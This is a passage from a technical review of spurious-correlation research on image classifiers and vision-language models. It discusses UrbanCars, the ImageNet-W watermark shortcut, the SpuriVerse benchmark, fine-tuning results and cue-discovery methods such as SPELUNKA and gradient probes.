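The object's weight itself can also rise. If every boat in the training set were on water and every fence on land, $z$ and $w$ would be identical and only the sum of their weights would matter. Gradient descent from zero would give each of them 1.47, and a penalty on the background would move the whole 2.94 to the object. Even when the cues are independent, one can slow the learning of the other during a limited training run, because each update is proportional to the model's remaining errors. If the background already predicts most labels,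 few errors remain to increase the object's weight, and removing the background brings those errors back.

The bird feature can also correct the same errors, but here it is too noisy to correct all of them. If its standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 1, the model without the background would correctly classify 97.2% of the birds beside the wrong object.

### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, the pasted car images that Sarridis and colleagues later used. The dataset tests correction methods on two cues at once, the scene behind the car and the object beside it. Sedans and hatchbacks count as urban, and trucks and vans count as country. The scenes and objects are also either urban, such as an alley or a fire hydrant, or country, such as a forest road or a cow.

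Each cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both cues therefore agree with the label in 90.25% of the images, and both disagree with it in 0.25%, or 20 of 8,000. The test set is balanced.

The classifiers were ResNet-50 networks with no language component. The table shows how many points accuracy falls below its average, where each group is weighted by its share of the training set.

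| Method | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Greying out the car or replacing its surroundings with noise | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
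| EIIL, first model trained for one pass | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, first model trained for two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix, a common way to vary training images, almost tripled the background gap. It pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The gap probably widened because this gives a patch of bare forest road part of the label "country". Some of the other increases that Li and colleagues count as amplification are tiny, such as the rise from 15.3 to 16.0 for greying and noise, and their table has no error ranges.

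Just Train Twice and EIIL both use a briefly trained model to find the images on which a shortcut fails, and EIIL then applies Group DRO to the groups it infers. After one pass through the data, the standard model's answers matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping after one pass therefore selects mostly images with a misleading background, and the second model learns to rely less on the background and more on the object. Stopping after two passes reverses this result. A user who knew of only one cue could easily choose the stopping point that increased the model's reliance on the other.

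### Uncovered or amplified?

Group labels for one cue have a similar effect. Each published gap covers only images where the *other* cue still helps, so it doesn't show whether a method increases the effect of the unlabelled cue or just removes the labelled cue that had been compensating for it. The toy model separates these two effects.

The published figures are detailed enough to separate the two. The table below adds the average drop in accuracy when the unlabelled cue changes from helpful to misleading, while the labelled cue is helpful in half of the images and misleading in the other half.

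| Method | Background labels: object gap | Background labels: average effect of object | Object labels: background gap | Object labels: average effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 11.3 | 33 | 15.4 | 37 |
| Group DRO | 26.9 | 40 | 31.4 | 44 |
| Domain-independent training | 27.0 | 28 | 36.1 | 38 |
| Subsampling | 36.4 | 38 | 60.2 | 64 |
| Last-layer retraining | 13.6 | 32 | 19.1 | 39 |

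Domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue, more than doubled both gaps. But the average effect of the object fell and that of the background hardly changed, so the method mostly uncovered a shortcut that was already there. Subsampling with object labels, which raised the background gap from 37 points to 64, is the clearest case of a method actually strengthening a shortcut. Balancing the groups left only 800 of the 8,000 training images, and with so few, the network probably learned the background, which is easier, instead of the cars.

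Uncovering still matters to users. If most of their images have the usual background, they will see the larger gap whatever its cause.

With labels for both cues, domain-independent training reduced both single-cue gaps to 2.2 points or less, but average accuracy fell to 89.0%. Subsampling lowered it much further, to 71.1%, because equalising all eight groups leaves only 80 images. Each further two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, so balancing every cue that someone can think of soon becomes impossible.

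### A watermark in ImageNet

The cues in UrbanCars are artificial, but Li and colleagues also found one already in ImageNet. Many of its training photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, so the standard ImageNet test could not reveal the shortcut.

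ImageNet-W is the ImageNet validation set with a transparent watermark over every image. The watermark cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Two contrastive VLMs with the same ViT-L/14 architecture, OpenAI's CLIP and one trained on LAION-400M, lost 4.4 and 4.9 points of zero-shot accuracy, and both gained 12 points on cartons. Cartons in LAION's web images often carry watermarks too.

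The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence of the shortcut than the overall fall, which could also come from the text covering part of each image. For OpenAI's CLIP, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points across all images, so the watermark shortcut can't explain much of its 4.4-point loss. The 12-point gain on cartons amounts to six images, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. The effect also depends on which text is used. Chinese numerals lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6.1 points, and the characters in ImageNet-W lowered accuracy more than any of the six alternatives.

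Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images in altered artistic styles made it less dependent on texture, but the accuracy gain from adding a watermark to carton images grew from 30 points to 36. Swapping backgrounds had the same side effect. The six-point increase amounts to only three images, and the overall drop in accuracy from the watermark barely changed in either case, so ImageNet gives much weaker evidence than UrbanCars that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another.

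### The last-layer ensemble

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose gives each known cue its own augmentation and its own final layer. One final layer trains on images with swapped backgrounds, another on images with swapped objects, and another on the originals. A further classifier learns to recognise which kind of alteration an image has had. At test time, its probabilities weight the scores of the different layers:

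$$S(x) = \sum_d P(d\mid x)\; h_d\big(\phi(x)\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the encoder's output, $d$ is a type of alteration and $h_d$ is the final layer trained on it. Separate layers help when the augmentations conflict, as when restyling an image makes a watermark stand out more.

On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced the gap with two misleading cues from 69.2 points to 5.9. Training only the final layers, with the encoder frozen, left a gap of 43.3 points, so most of the improvement came from training the encoder on the swapped images. On ImageNet, where the encoder stayed frozen, the ensemble cut the drop caused by the watermark from 25.4 points to 6.2 and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8.

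The method needs no cue labels for its training images, but the user must know the number and type of cues and be able to alter each one. For UrbanCars, this required exact outlines of every car and object. Li and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on validation images labelled for both cues to decide when to stop training. If an image has a cue that nobody anticipated, it gets whatever mixture of layers the alteration classifier outputs.

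### SpuriVerse

A generative VLM answers questions about almost anything, so nobody could list its cues in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from the mistakes of real models instead. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, took five steps to build:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of them.
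3. For each of these, it wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each description.
5. A question stayed in the benchmark if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower on the images with the cue.

This left 124 correlations, each with one real photograph and ten synthetic images. In a typical case, someone holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. Some cases, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, look more like ordinary confusion than a spurious correlation as usually defined.

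Ten images per description is also a small sample. A model guessing at random, with a 50% chance of being right on each image, would show a drop of at least 30 points about 13% of the time, and a question passed if any one of three models showed such a drop. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little effect, although a model's answers seldom vary that much between similar images.

None of the 15 models tested scored above 35.0% on the real photographs, where random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 68% and 85%. A score below chance suggests that something in the picture leads models to a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o was bound to score low (17.3%) because the test included only photographs it had already got wrong, and this selection probably lowers the scores of similar models too. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so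 newer ones may do better.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the photographs from 16.1% to 25.0% but did not help Llama-3.2-11B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Warning the models that the image might contain misleading features raised accuracy for all three, to 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%, and changed their accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points. Hosseini and colleagues had found no significant benefit from telling models which cues were spurious. In a multiple-choice test, though, such a warning is also a hint that the most tempting option is wrong.

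### Fine-tuning on other correlations

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested whether models can learn to resist shortcuts in general. It fine-tuned two generative VLMs on about 80% of the correlation types, including those used for validation, and tested them on the rest. The fine-tuning used LoRA on both the vision and language layers. The table gives averages over five splits of the data.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading photographs | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
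|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Misleading photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Misleading synthetic images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Misleading synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on misleading synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of misleading photographs. The paper interprets this as a general skill of attending less to a dominant cue and more to the whole scene. It attributes the losses on ordinary questions to the same change, since a shortcut often gives the right answer.

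Every misleading training example includes a tempting answer that is wrong. A model could therefore do better on new correlations just by learning to find the tempting answer and reject it, but this would hurt its performance on ordinary questions.

That rule alone could produce scores close to those in the table. A random-guessing score of 40.7% implies that many questions have only two options. If the rest all have four, about 63% of questions have two. A model that always ruled out the tempting option and guessed among the others would then score about 75%.

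The models can't be rejecting the tempting answer every time, because they would fail most ordinary questions, where that answer is usually right. Both models also did much better on misleading photographs after training on synthetic misleading images and ordinary questions, so they haven't simply learned to reject the obvious answer in computer-generated pictures. The best sign of real resistance is Qwen's gain of about ten points from training on photographs, with no loss on ordinary questions. But each split has only about 25 test photographs, so the gain amounts to two or three questions, and results varied by about seven points between splits.

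The fine-tuning probably taught the model partly to use the whole scene and partly to reject whichever option the shortcut suggests. Showing the fine-tuned model someone holding an umbrella in the rain would help separate the two. It should answer "rainy" if it uses the whole scene, but would answer "sunny" if it has learned to reject the option an umbrella suggests. Questions without listed options would also help, because there would be no suggested option to reject. The paper leaves open-ended answers to future work.

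### Finding cues nobody has named

Someone has to find a cue before a model can be trained against it. RaVL's discovery stage looks for image regions that correlate with a model's mistakes, but it needs class labels. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that works without labels or a classification task. The paper studies image search, in which a contrastive VLM ranks pictures by how well they match a query.

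A captioning model describes every picture in the set, and a language model extracts the things that each caption mentions, such as "smiling" or "brick wall". After merging terms with the same meaning, SPELUNKA compares how often each element $e$ appears among the $k$ highest-ranked pictures and in the whole set:

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

If 40% of the faces in a collection are smiling but 70% of the top results for "good person" are, the model ranks smiling faces higher for that query. SPELUNKA resamples the pictures 1,000 times and reports an element such as smiling only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

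The captioner will make mistakes, and it may be biased as well. Suppose it mentions an element in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and in a share $\beta$ of those that don't. If the true frequency is $p$, the expected frequency in the captions is $\beta + (\alpha-\beta)p$. The $\beta$ drops out of the difference between the two sets, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{captions}}(e)] = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e).$$

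With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, smiles would appear in the captions of 45% of the top pictures and 30% of the whole set. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15 but keeps its sign, as it always will if the captioner does better than chance.

However, this proof assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same among the top pictures as in the whole set. Suppose that 40% of men and 40% of women smile, and that women make up 80% of the top pictures but half of the whole set. If the captioner mentions 90% of women's smiles and 30% of men's, smiles will seem over-represented among the top pictures by about seven percentage points when they aren't. The main captioner, BLIP, is itself a VLM and could easily have such a bias. Parent and colleagues got similar results with two other captioners, but those captioners may have the same bias.

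Small differences also need caution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed difference lies within

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\Big)\ln\tfrac4\delta}$$

of its expected value, where $n$ is the size of the whole set. For the top 100 of 2,000 pictures and 95% confidence, this is about 15 points. SPELUNKA usually reports differences from five points upward, for which it relies on the resampling and not on this guarantee.

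Most of the associations carried over to new data. For the query "person", the model AIMv2 ranked FairFace photographs of Asian women and men disproportionately high, by 18.7 and 16.9 points. Of the 15 associations that could also be tested on UTKFace, another face dataset, 14 had the same direction, though several were much weaker.

In the most convincing test, Parent and colleagues planted a cue by turning a random half of their television pictures grey, then searched for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 results was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. SPELUNKA correctly identified the cue. After they removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, grey pictures appeared in the results about as often as in the whole set.

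The comparison with other methods is less conclusive. A classifier using 16 of SPELUNKA's elements predicted which pictures would be in the top 5% with an average AUC of 0.93. For jewellery, the AUC was also 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. But the classifier's inputs were CLIP's own similarities to those elements, so the test measures how well some of CLIP's scores predict another. With SPELUNKA, as with RaVL, a person has to separate spurious cues from fair ones, such as a ring in a search for "jewellery".

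### Probing a model's mistakes

Captions can only reveal cues that have names. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (May 2026), Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues look for cues inside the model instead. Their method needs class labels but no information about the cue. They have tested it only on image classifiers with no language component.

They cut images into patches and factorise the network's activations into a small number of non-negative components, which they call concepts. One might respond to feathers and another to open water. They then take each misclassified image and change its activations $a$ by one gradient step that reduces the loss $L$:

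$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L ,$$

where $d$ is the step size. The model's weights stay the same.

If the network misses a waterbird on land, the step tends to add water, because the bird is already in the picture. If the network mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, the step tends to remove the water. A concept's bias score for a class is the average of two net shares: the share of missed examples of the class in which the step switches the concept on, and the share of images wrongly assigned to the class in which the step switches it off.

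Setting the high-scoring concepts to zero raised a ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 improved from 43.4% to 53.8%. The method needs no retraining, but methods that retrain with group labels reach about 90%. On coloured digits, where colour was the cue, removing the concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 15.0% with one set of audit images. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the components mixed colour with the shape of the digit.

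The CelebA concepts matched gender only weakly. They responded to features such as hair length, lips and eye make-up, which a search for "gender" might have missed. However, Vitry and colleagues chose the cut-off for the bias score partly by checking it against the known backgrounds in Waterbirds, a check that isn't possible when the cue is unknown.

### Cues that discovery misses

If a captioner never mentions a cue, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, and so is the difference in the captions, however strongly the VLM relies on that cue. Invisible camera traces are an extreme example, but a captioner could also leave out a slight colour tint or a small mark at the edge of an X-ray. SPELUNKA also ignores anything that appears fewer than ten times.

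SPELUNKA also tests each element separately, so it can miss a bias that depends on a combination of elements. For example, a model might rank women higher in kitchens and men higher in garages. If the two preferences balance, women, men, kitchens and garages will each appear among the top pictures in the same proportion as in the whole set, and SPELUNKA will report nothing.

Gradient probes don't depend on words, but they need examples of the model's mistakes, so they work poorly when the model makes very few on the available images, even if it would fail badly on others. They also struggle with cues that are spread across the picture, because each concept comes from small patches. Neither method can find a cue that is absent from the images it examines, and SPELUNKA can't detect one that is present in all of them, such as a marker on every X-ray from a single hospital.

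An audit that ranks cues by how much they lower accuracy has to be repeated on the retrained model. In UrbanCars, a misleading object on its own lowered the standard model's accuracy by only about 11 points, so an audit before retraining might have ranked it low. After subsampling to correct for the background, it lowered accuracy by 36 points.
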